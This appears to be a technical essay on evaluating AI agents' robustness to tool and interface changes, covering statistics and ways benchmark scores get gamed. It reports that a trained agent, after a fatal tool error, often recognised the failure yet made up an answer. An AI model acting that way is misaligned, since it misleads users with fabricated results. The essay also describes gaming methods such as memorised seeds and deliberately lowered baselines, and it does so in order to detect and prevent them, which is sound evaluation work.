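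That conclusion is sound for agents like UI-TARS, whose scores vary widely between versions, but the comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The reported setup used three random seeds per task. If an agent has a 90% chance of passing a task in every version, three runs in one version will usually all pass, which gives a deviation of 0, and the average deviation over many such sets is about 0.16. Pooling 24 runs from eight versions gives about 0.28, even though the versions are equally easy. More runs per version would reduce this bias.

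### A ratio that stops at 1

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use the retained share as one of twelve measures of reliability. They define environment robustness as

R = min(accuracy after the change / baseline accuracy, 1).

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, with 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so they used the remaining 26.

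The changes were of medium strength. On τ-bench, for example, `flight_number` became `flightNumber`, 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, and the tool's response gained an extra outer layer. The software translated new parameter names back into the old ones before running a tool, so the database worked as before.

Most models scored close to 1.0 on τ-bench and high on GAIA. Rewording the instructions separated the models much more clearly. The high scores show that current agents cope well with reformatted data, but they are weak evidence of how agents would handle larger updates. Rabanser and colleagues note that they didn't test database migrations, new API versions or shifting document layouts.

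Capping the ratio at 1 hides improvements, which can be large. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved about twice as many tasks in the newest QGIS release as in the oldest, but its capped ratio would be 1, as if nothing had changed. The cap also makes random variation look like a decline. Suppose an agent passes 13 of 26 tasks at first, and after a harmless change it is equally likely to pass 12 or 14. Its capped ratio will be 0.92 or 1, for an average of 0.96, even though the agent still passes 13 tasks on average. Designers can avoid both problems by publishing the uncapped ratio.

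Environment robustness also makes up only a ninth of the study's overall reliability score, because it is one of three equally weighted parts of robustness, which is one of three equally weighted parts of the total. If an agent lost half its accuracy after every interface change, its overall score would fall by only about 0.06.

### Harder tasks or failure to adapt

A lower score after a change can mean that the agent failed to adapt or that the new version is harder for everyone. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate the two by comparing an old model with one retrained for the new period. If A(t, u) is the accuracy at time u of a model trained at time t, their basic ratio is

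g(t, u) = A(t, u) / A(u, u).

They also cap it at 1. To score a model over several future periods, they divide its average accuracy by the average accuracy of the retrained models.

One of their tests asks a model to classify portraits from American high-school yearbooks between 1930 and 2013 by gender. Around 1970, one model's accuracy was about 99% on photographs from its training period and 77% on later ones. The 77% was about 90% of the retrained model's score, so the retrained model must have scored about 86%. Of the 22 points lost, roughly 13 came from the later photographs being harder and nine from the old model not being retrained.

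The ratio measures a model's performance relative to its own retrained version, so it can't replace accuracy. On satellite images, the method with the highest ratio (80%) averaged 26.8% accuracy on future years, while simple fine-tuning had a ratio of 76% and averaged 27.1% accuracy.

*Experience Rot* makes a similar comparison for agents that learn from experience. Suppose the airline's agent completes 80% of bookings before an update and 64% afterward with its old notes, while an identical agent that has practiced only on the new version completes 72%. Half of the 16-point drop then comes from a harder interface and half from outdated notes, and the ratio of the first agent's score after the update to the second's is 0.64/0.72, or 0.89. This ratio is more informative about adaptation than Δτ-Bench's measures, which are based only on performance after a change. But the second agent needs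 as much practice on the new version as the first had on the old one, or the ratio will overstate how well the first adapted.

### Control runs

Designers sometimes keep only the tasks that an agent passed at first, so that any later failure appears to come from the change. This selection makes the score drop even when nothing has changed. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of passing each of 100 tasks. It passes about 80 in the first run. If the designers rerun those 80 tasks in the same version, it passes about 64, an apparent loss of 20%.

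Rerunning all 100 tasks would give about 80 passes again, because the agent would also pass about 16 of the 20 tasks it failed the first time. Designers should therefore keep every task in the comparison. Designers who want to exclude tasks that are too hard for an agent can choose the tasks with one run and measure the baseline with another.

Evaluators should also run the unchanged version a second time as a control, under the same conditions as the changed version. The difference between the two unchanged runs shows how much a score can vary even when the test stays the same.

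For web agents, results on individual tasks are far less stable than averages. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*, repeated runs on 224 tasks on a classified ads site. Even with a fixed random seed and a temperature of zero, the outcome changed on 12% to 14% of the tasks. Most of these changes canceled out, so the average success rate moved by only 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points. A list of tasks that failed only after an update could therefore include many that would have failed on a rerun without the update.

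If d of n tasks change outcome between two runs, and each change is equally likely to go either way, the standard deviation of the difference in score is

√d / n.

When 27 to 32 of 224 tasks change outcome, the standard error of the difference is 2.3 to 2.5 points. Wei and colleagues require a difference of about 3.8 to 4.2 points before treating it as more than noise. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about 10% of the time. The more common 5% standard would require 4.5 to 5 points. Wei and colleagues also note that their websites kept changes from earlier runs, which could systematically raise or lower later scores. Designers can reduce this risk by restoring the environment before each run and alternating between the old and new versions.

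Noise levels differ greatly between kinds of agent. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models ten times each on 150 tool-calling tasks at temperature zero, and at most 2.7% of the tasks ever changed outcome. By contrast, *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports standard deviations of 3.5 to 4.1 points between runs of coding agents on the same 87 tasks. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points, so running each version only once could easily miss a ten-point drop.

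Control runs can be expensive. Running each of the 32 combinations in the coding study three times would have cost about $7,500. The researchers repeated 17 of them and assumed that the other 15 were as noisy as the matching baselines. That assumption is risky in a drift test, because a change that lowers an agent's chance of passing a task from 95% to 50% also makes its results vary much more. Designers with a limited budget should repeat at least some runs on the changed version too.

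### Paired tests

Running the same tasks in both versions lets designers compare the results task by task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such paired comparisons whenever practical, because they remove the variation caused by differences in task difficulty.

McNemar's exact test is suitable for tasks with only two outcomes. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses it to compare a Yiddish language model with a general one. The test ignores tasks with the same result in both versions. Let b be the number of tasks that the agent passes only in the old version and c the number it passes only in the new one. If the change makes no difference, each of these b + c tasks is equally likely to count toward b or c.

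Suppose the airline's agent attempts 200 tasks in each version, with these results:

| | Passes new version | Fails new version |
|---|---|---|
| Passes old version | 134 | 26 |
| Fails old version | 10 | 30 |

The system's score falls from 80% to 72%. Only 36 tasks have different results, and 26 of those have the better result under the old version. Flipping a fair coin 36 times would give a split at least this uneven about 1.1% of the time. An unpaired test, which treats the two sets of results as unrelated samples, gives a probability of about 6%, which most researchers would not accept as clear evidence of a change.

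Designers should also report the size of the drop and its uncertainty. The standard error of the paired difference is

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n,

or about 2.9 points here. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 2 to 14 points, so the update probably did harm, but the harm could be trivial or serious.

Repeated runs of the same task aren't independent, so designers can average the results for each task in each version and apply a paired test to the averages. When tasks come in related groups, such as ten variations on one refund request, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the similarity within each group.

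Testing many changes increases the chance of a false alarm. With seven independent comparisons at the 5% level, at least one will appear significant about 30% of the time, even if no change has any effect. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.7% for seven. The 1.1% result in the example would then no longer be significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) combines pairing with a correction for multiple comparisons to rank several models at once. Designers could adapt this method to compare several environment versions.

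### Count changes, not runs

A paired test can show that a particular update hurt an agent, but not how the agent will handle the next update, because the test contains only one change. To generalize, designers need a sample of changes. The sample size is the number of independent changes, however many times they test each one.

Let σ be the standard deviation of an agent's true success rate from one version to another. With V randomly chosen versions, R independent runs in each, and an average success rate p, the standard error of the average is approximately

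√( σ²/V + p(1 − p)/(V × R) ).

Adding runs shrinks only the second term. If σ is 0.10 and V is 8, the first term alone gives a standard error of 0.10/√8, or about 0.035. The table assumes an average success rate of 0.80.

| Versions | Runs per version | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 800 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.036 |
| 80 | 10 | 800 | 0.018 |

Running each of the eight versions ten times as often barely reduces the standard error, but spreading the original 800 runs over 80 versions halves it. Treating the 8,000 runs as independent would give a standard error of 0.0045, about eight times too small.

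Kimi-VL's scores on the eight versions in OpenApps average 13.5%, with a standard deviation of almost exactly 10 percentage points. If the eight versions were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for its average success rate across all such versions would run from about 5% to 22%. The interval is wide even though the study included more than 10,000 runs.

But Ullrich and colleagues chose the eight versions by hand, not at random, and one of them is the default. Three of the other seven change the apps' descriptions, and none moves a button or adds a step. No formula can turn the results into an estimate for the versions that users will meet, because nobody knows how the chosen versions relate to those.

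The researchers also ran a smaller test with somewhat more realistic changes, using three popular fonts, three popular color schemes, and text in French, German and Spanish. The tasks were to add items to the to-do list. GPT-4o succeeded every time when it had both the page's text and a screenshot, and failed every time when it had only the screenshot. UI-TARS always succeeded except with the Roboto font, where its success rate was 33%. Choosing popular designs makes the test more relevant, but popular fonts are not a random sample of fonts.

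Designers who want to generalize beyond the updates they test can list real updates, draw some at random and treat each as one observation. They should count related edits, such as the same new parameter on dozens of tools, as one change, because an agent that copes with one will probably cope with the rest. Each version in a chain also contains the changes before it, so several separate chains are better evidence than one long chain.

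The tasks are a sample too, so 15 short tasks would be little evidence of how an agent handles longer work, even with 80 random versions. Designers who have only a few hand-picked versions can still report a score for each, with its own confidence interval, and extra runs make those intervals narrower.

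## How drift scores are gamed and how to prevent it

Gaming a drift score means raising it without making the agent better at handling changes outside the test, so even a precise score can be misleading. Once people rank agents by the score, developers have a reason to raise it by any means, and researchers who test their own method have a reason to choose conditions that favor it. Developers can also game a score unintentionally, because fixing every failure that a public benchmark exposes gradually fits the agent to that benchmark.

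### Training on the published changes

Designers often publish the program that generates a benchmark's changes so that others can check it. Developers can also run the program on thousands of other tasks and train an agent on the results. Suppose the program always renames `date` to `departure_date`, `travel_date` or `day_of_flight`. An agent can learn these three names and pass every renaming test without learning to read a tool's description.

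Training on varied changes can also be good preparation if the generator imitates real updates well. Agents trained on five of *TimeWarp*'s designs also improved on a sixth they had never seen. A large gain on the generator's own kinds of change with little gain on any other is a warning sign. Designers can check for this with held-out operators, which are kinds of change that they keep secret from developers and use only for testing.

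### Repair layers that fit the test

A developer can also leave the agent unchanged and add a repair layer, a program that intercepts and corrects its tool calls. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies 22 kinds of change to 199 single-request tasks. Six of the changes make the agent's first tool call fail, for example with a timeout. The agent then gets another turn and earns full credit if it makes the correct call. A layer that repeated the first call after any error would probably recover most of the lost points. On a real airline's system, that layer could buy a second seat, because a booking may go through even though the reply times out.

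If a layer relies on a benchmark's exact parameter names or error messages, the score will fall sharply when someone rewords them. General checks, like those of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, are more useful. Developers should report scores with the layer on and off in both environments. Benchmark designers should include changes that leave a call valid but alter its result.

### Memorized seeds

A random generator usually starts from a seed, a number that determines everything the generator produces. A public seed lets anyone repeat a test exactly, but it also lets developers generate the test versions in advance, work out the correct calls and store them.

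Evaluators can detect whether an agent has been tuned to a public seed by running the same generator with a new seed. Suppose an agent passes 156 of 200 tasks (78%) with the public seed and 132 of 200 (66%) with a new one. The 12-point gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Evaluators can prevent the problem by drawing the seed only after developers have submitted their agents.

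New random seeds don't help when a change involves no randomness. In AgentRobustBench, for example, fixed rules produce the five kinds of change that add a second tool with the same name. The benchmark's public leaderboard also scores files of answers to published tasks, so its maintainers can't tell whether a person corrected some of the answers. To prevent gaming, they would have to run the agents themselves on tasks that nobody has seen.

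Evaluators can also easily run many seeds and report only the luckiest result. If chance moves a score by about three points from one seed to the next, the best of 20 seeds will be nearly six points above the average. They should therefore report the average over all the seeds they tried.

### Lowering the baseline

When a benchmark ranks agents by the share of the baseline they retain, a developer can improve an agent's ranking by making it worse. Suppose the airline's agent could complete 80% of bookings before an update and 68% afterward, retaining 85% of its baseline. Its developer then makes it refuse tasks that depend on fragile tools, so it completes only 60% before the update and 57% afterward, but retains 95%.

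| Version of the agent | Baseline score | Drifted score | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ability | 0.80 | 0.68 | 85% |
| Refuses tasks with fragile tools | 0.60 | 0.57 | 95% |
| Refuses exactly the tasks it would lose | 0.68 | 0.68 | 100% |

The second version looks ten points more robust, although it completes 11 fewer bookings per hundred after the update. The manipulation in the last row is harder to detect. If the update only turns successes into failures, a developer who knows which 12 bookings the agent will lose can make it fail them before the update too. The share retained then rises to 100% and the drifted score stays the same, so the only sign of manipulation is the low baseline.

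Weak models can look robust without any manipulation. After the runtime errors in AgentRobustBench, Llama-3.2-3B lost 17 points, the smallest drop of the 21 models, but it still solved fewer tasks than LoopTool-32B, which lost 40.

Designers should publish both the baseline score and the score after the changes, and compare the baseline with the same model's results elsewhere. Both scores must come from the same tasks. Zhou and colleagues drew tasks from five benchmarks but couldn't add duplicate tools or misleading tool information to the tasks from one of them. When they subtracted the scores for these changes from the baseline, the baseline still included those tasks, so part of the reported drop could come from the different mix of tasks.

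### Choices that favor a designer's own method

Researchers who propose a method often design the test for it too. Suppose a new method succeeds on 84% of tasks after mild changes, 76% after medium ones, and 41% after heavy ones, while an older method succeeds on 85%, 68%, and 43%. The new method leads by less than two points on average, but researchers who report only the medium level can claim an eight-point lead.

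Dropping changes can have an even larger effect. If a method succeeds 80% of the time on eight kinds of change and 20% of the time on two others, its average is 68%. Dropping the two hard kinds raises it to 80%. Designers may have a good reason to drop a change, such as a task that has become impossible. They should establish this with a reference solution or a human tester, not by checking which changes their method failed on.

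Readers should be suspicious if a paper reports only one severity level without explaining why, or if its published code includes operators that are missing from its results. Designers can avoid this by fixing the levels, operators, weights and exclusion rules before running any method, and then reporting everything.

### Lessons from distorted images

Image recognition researchers faced the problem of fitting to known changes years earlier. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. Networks trained on one distortion beat people at recognizing images with that distortion. The paper also tested whether this training carried over to other distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts each pixel's brightness by a random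 amount. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than guessing on uniform noise.

Training on more distortions didn't solve the problem. Networks trained on every distortion except one kind of noise recognized only 11% to 14% of images with that noise. Guessing would get about 6% right, and a network trained on that noise got more than 70%.

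Researchers who used ImageNet-C, a popular benchmark with 15 kinds of image corruption, tried to keep the test corruptions out of their training data. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this precaution isn't enough. Overlaying shifted copies of an image produces something like motion blur, and training on these overlaid images helped networks recognize blurred images even though the training data contained no motion blur.

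To measure how close training came to the test, they described each image change by its average effect f on a network's internal features. The distance from a training method to a test corruption c is

d = min ‖f(a) − f(c)‖,

where a runs over a large sample of the training changes and f(c) is an average over many versions of the corruption. The formula uses the closest training change because a few examples can be enough. In one experiment, the error on a type of noise stayed low until that noise had almost disappeared from the training mix. Across 512 training methods, smaller distances went with lower errors for most corruptions.

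Mintun and colleagues then created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C that were also about as hard, on average, for a network with ordinary training. They set the selection rule before looking at the results of the special training methods. The table shows three of the error rates (%).

| Training method | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
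| Patch Gaussian, which adds patches of noise | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix, which blends altered copies of an image | 49.2 | 52.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix reduced error on ImageNet-C by almost the same amount, 8.8 and 8.9 points. On the ten dissimilar corruptions, Patch Gaussian's improvement fell to 1.1 points and AugMix's to 5.3, so most of Patch Gaussian's gain was specific to ImageNet-C. The results also depended heavily on which corruptions were in the new set. Without two of the ten, Patch Gaussian's error would have been 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training.

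The two studies seem to disagree about whether training on similar distortions helps because they judged similarity differently. Geirhos and colleagues used two kinds of noise that look alike to people, while Mintun and colleagues measured similarity inside a network. Designers of agent benchmarks therefore can't rely on their own impression of whether a held-out operator is new to a model. The issue still matters in image recognition, where training on altered images remains a main way to make models robust, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026).

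### Does training on some changes help with others?

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B. The changes they held out gave misleading information about tools. For example, a wrong tool might have a name ending in `_Budget` even though its description lists a higher cost.

| Changes in the training examples | Success with misleading tool information |
|---|---|
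| None | 18.8% |
| Reworded text and extra tools | 23.0% |
| The same, plus misleading tool information | 30.3% |

The last two training sets were the same size. Training on the tested kind of change raised success by 11.5 points, compared with 4.2 points for training on other kinds. A benchmark that tested only kinds of change seen in training would have counted all 11.5 points as robustness.

The researchers never trained the model on runtime errors, but training on the other kinds of change reduced its failures after such errors from 808 to 702 in 1,194 tests. The model gave up without another tool call about 240 times, down from 380, but its wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. Its success on unchanged tasks stayed at about 64%, so a lower baseline can't explain the improvement. The model seems to have really learned to persist, but the test makes it look better than it is because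 repeating a call never does any harm there.

### How different are ToolQA-D's two sets of changes?

*Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ToolQA-D, a benchmark that uses changed tools for both training and testing. The agent's instructions always describe the original tools, but the server may run the originals, a changed version for training, or a second changed version reserved for testing. If the agent calls an outdated tool, an error message names the replacement and gives an example of its parameters.

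The table shows the success rates (%) of Llama3-8B, a model from 2024, on the easier questions.

| Training | Original tools | Training version | Test-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 35.5 | 31.5 | 10.7 |
| On original tools | 70.2 | 37.2 | 20.4 |
| On the changed training version | 66.7 | 66.2 | 61.6 |

After training on changed tools, the model lost fewer than five points when switched to the test-only version. The untrained model lost 21 points on the same switch, so the test-only version was probably harder, which makes the trained model's small loss more impressive. Running untrained models on both versions helps separate the difficulty of new changes from a failure to generalize.

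Side by side, the test-only and training versions of ToolQA-D look much more alike than Chen and colleagues suggest when they describe them as completely different.

| Original tool | Training version | Test-only version |
|---|---|---|
| `LoadDB`, with the parameter `DBName` | `InitializeDatabase`, with `DatabaseName` | `Init_DB`, with `DatabaseName` |
| `FilterDB`, with all filters in `condition` | `Apply_Database_Filters`, with `condition1` and `condition2` | `DoFilter_OnDatabase`, with `filterCriteria1` and `filterCriteria2` |
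| `PythonInterpreter`, with plain code | `Execute_Python_Script`, with an introductory phrase before the code | `Process_Python_Code`, with a different introductory phrase |

GPT-4 produced both versions. Eleven tools change, and ten of them have the same kinds of change in both versions. The exception looks up the link between two points in a graph. Both versions combine the two points into one piece of text, but the test-only version also includes the graph's name.

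ToolQA-D therefore tests agents on unseen wording much more than on unseen kinds of change. Its error messages also follow one pattern, so an agent can succeed by reading the message and calling the tool it names. That skill is valuable, since in a sample of 50 failures for each model, the model trained on original tools kept calling outdated tools in 78% of cases, compared with 2% for the model trained on changed tools. To test for broader learning, designers could remove the replacement's name from the error message, or add a change that causes no error, such as the airline's new date format.

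### Agents trained in an unchanging world

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) held out entire kinds of change. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about places in Beijing using 12 tools that never changed, then altered the requests, the tools or the tools' responses for testing. The changes fall into four groups:

- *Perception:* vague or wordy requests, a new format for tool calls, renamed tools, names replaced by random codes, and familiar tools whose new descriptions forbid their old use.
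- *Interaction:* results in a new format, errors, empty results, and messages that direct the agent to a different value or tool.
- *Reasoning:* new calculation rules, tools that combine two steps, and tools that depend on each other in the reverse order.
- *Internalization:* requests with missing information, fatal errors with no alternative tool, and a move from map searches to medical registration.

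The researchers compared two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce correct solutions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the tasks itself and receives a reward for correct answers in the right format. The table gives success rates (%) at the end of training. Where the researchers tested each tool separately, the rate is an average over three tools.

| Test condition | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
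|---|---|---|
| No change | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Tools renamed with synonyms | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| Tool names replaced by random codes | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Familiar tool no longer suitable | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Message names a replacement tool | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Move to medical registration | 59.2 | 87.8 |
| Tool dependencies reversed | 39.7 | 43.6 |

The model trained by reinforcement learning held up much better than the supervised model in most tests. When a message named a replacement tool, the supervised model often ignored it and invented a result, while the reinforcement learning model usually followed it. But reversing the dependencies between tools cut both models to about 48% of their baseline performance. Both also rarely refused an impossible task. After a fatal error, the reinforcement learning model often identified the failure but made up an answer anyway.

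The model trained with reinforcement learning received basic error codes when it made mistakes, whereas the supervised model's training examples contained only successful calls. Some of the advantage may therefore come from practice with error messages rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Researchers can also change the gap they report by choosing when to stop training. With reversed dependencies, the supervised model scored 15.1% after 600 training steps and 39.7% after 800, although its baseline had hardly changed. It would be more than 28 points below the final score for reinforcement learning at 600 steps, but only four points below at 800.

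Lv and colleagues then altered 30% of the supervised training examples. They added messages that redirected the agent, added fatal errors that called for a refusal, and renamed tools. Correct refusals after a fatal error rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. The researchers generated the training changes without the list of test variations, but fatal errors appeared in both training and testing. When they trained with only the redirecting messages or only the renamed tools, the refusal rate was about 2%. So the model learned to refuse after this kind of error, which is useful but doesn't show that it can recognize other impossible tasks.

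The researchers' choice of tests probably also made the remedy look stronger. For familiar tools that were no longer suitable, they reported its effect on a price tool, where the ordinary supervised model had lost half its baseline performance, compared with 31% and 37% on the other two tools. They state that they chose the most challenging tasks, so this is a reasonable stress test, but it doesn't measure the average benefit.

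### Defenses and their costs

No single defense prevents every kind of gaming.

| Defense | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private seeds | Memorized answers | Training on the public generator | Outsiders can't repeat the test until the seed is public |
| Held-out operators | Fitting to known kinds of change | Training on similar changes | Designers need new operators regularly |
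| Releases newer than the model's training data | Memorized code and manuals | Training on similar updates | Each release is useful only until newer models arrive |
| Drift distribution fixed in advance | Choosing favorable severities and weights | Fitting to the announced distribution | Errors in the plan are harder to correct |
| Baseline and drifted scores published together | Ratios that hide a low baseline | Every kind of overfitting | Almost none |

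Private seeds take little effort to use, and designers can make them easier to trust by publishing a cryptographic hash of a long random seed before the test. The hash is a short code computed from the seed, and nobody can work backward from it to find the seed. After the test, the designers publish the seed, so anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that they didn't switch seeds after seeing the results.

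Held-out operators give better evidence of real learning, but they become less useful as developers learn about them. A developer who submits 20 versions of an agent and keeps the best one learns something about the hidden changes from the scores alone, so designers should limit submissions. If a company runs the model on its own servers, evaluators have to send it the changed tool descriptions during the test. Evaluators should have an agreement that the company won't train on these descriptions, or assume that the operators are no longer secret. Mintun and colleagues recommend separate sets of dissimilar changes for development and final testing, which would let developers tune their agents without seeing the changes in the final test.

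Designers don't need to invent secrets if they test with releases newer than the model's training data, though an agent may find the manuals for those releases online. Designers should allow the agent to look them up if it will have web access in normal use. However, models from different years will face different releases, so designers will need to link the scores before anyone can compare them.

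A distribution fixed in advance can turn out to be wrong. If a planned change makes a task impossible, the designers should be able to remove it, because a rule intended to prevent selective reporting shouldn't force them to keep a faulty test. But they should explain why they removed the change and publish the results with and without it.

Secrecy makes it harder for developers to fit an agent to a test, but it also makes faults in the test harder to find. Outsiders can't check whether hidden tasks are solvable or whether the changes are realistic. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken, but its staff had to read the tasks to make that estimate. A designer with a secret test could also favor a particular agent without anyone noticing. But a fully public test lets developers train on it, and the image experiments suggest that even a small number of matching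 examples can raise a score.

A good compromise is to publish the checker, the weights and most of the operators, and to keep a few operators secret for a fixed period. Independent auditors should be able to inspect the secret operators, and the designers should publish them when they introduce replacements. Outsiders can then check every past round in full. A large gap between scores on the public and secret operators would suggest overfitting, though four or five secret operators are too few to measure the gap precisely.

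### A checklist for published drift scores

- Do the baseline and drifted scores appear together, and do they come from the same tasks and settings?
- Is the baseline close to what the same model achieves elsewhere?
- Did the designers fix the kinds, sizes and weights of the changes before seeing any results?
- Do the results cover every severity level, and do the designers explain every exclusion?
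- Did the developers have access to the change generator or the seeds, and did they train on its output?
- How well does the agent handle kinds of change, and not just new wording, that it never practiced?
- Does the agent use a repair layer, and what does it score without one?
- Does the checker examine the final result, or could an agent satisfy it without completing the task?
- Has anyone independent of the designers and developers inspected the tasks or repeated the test?
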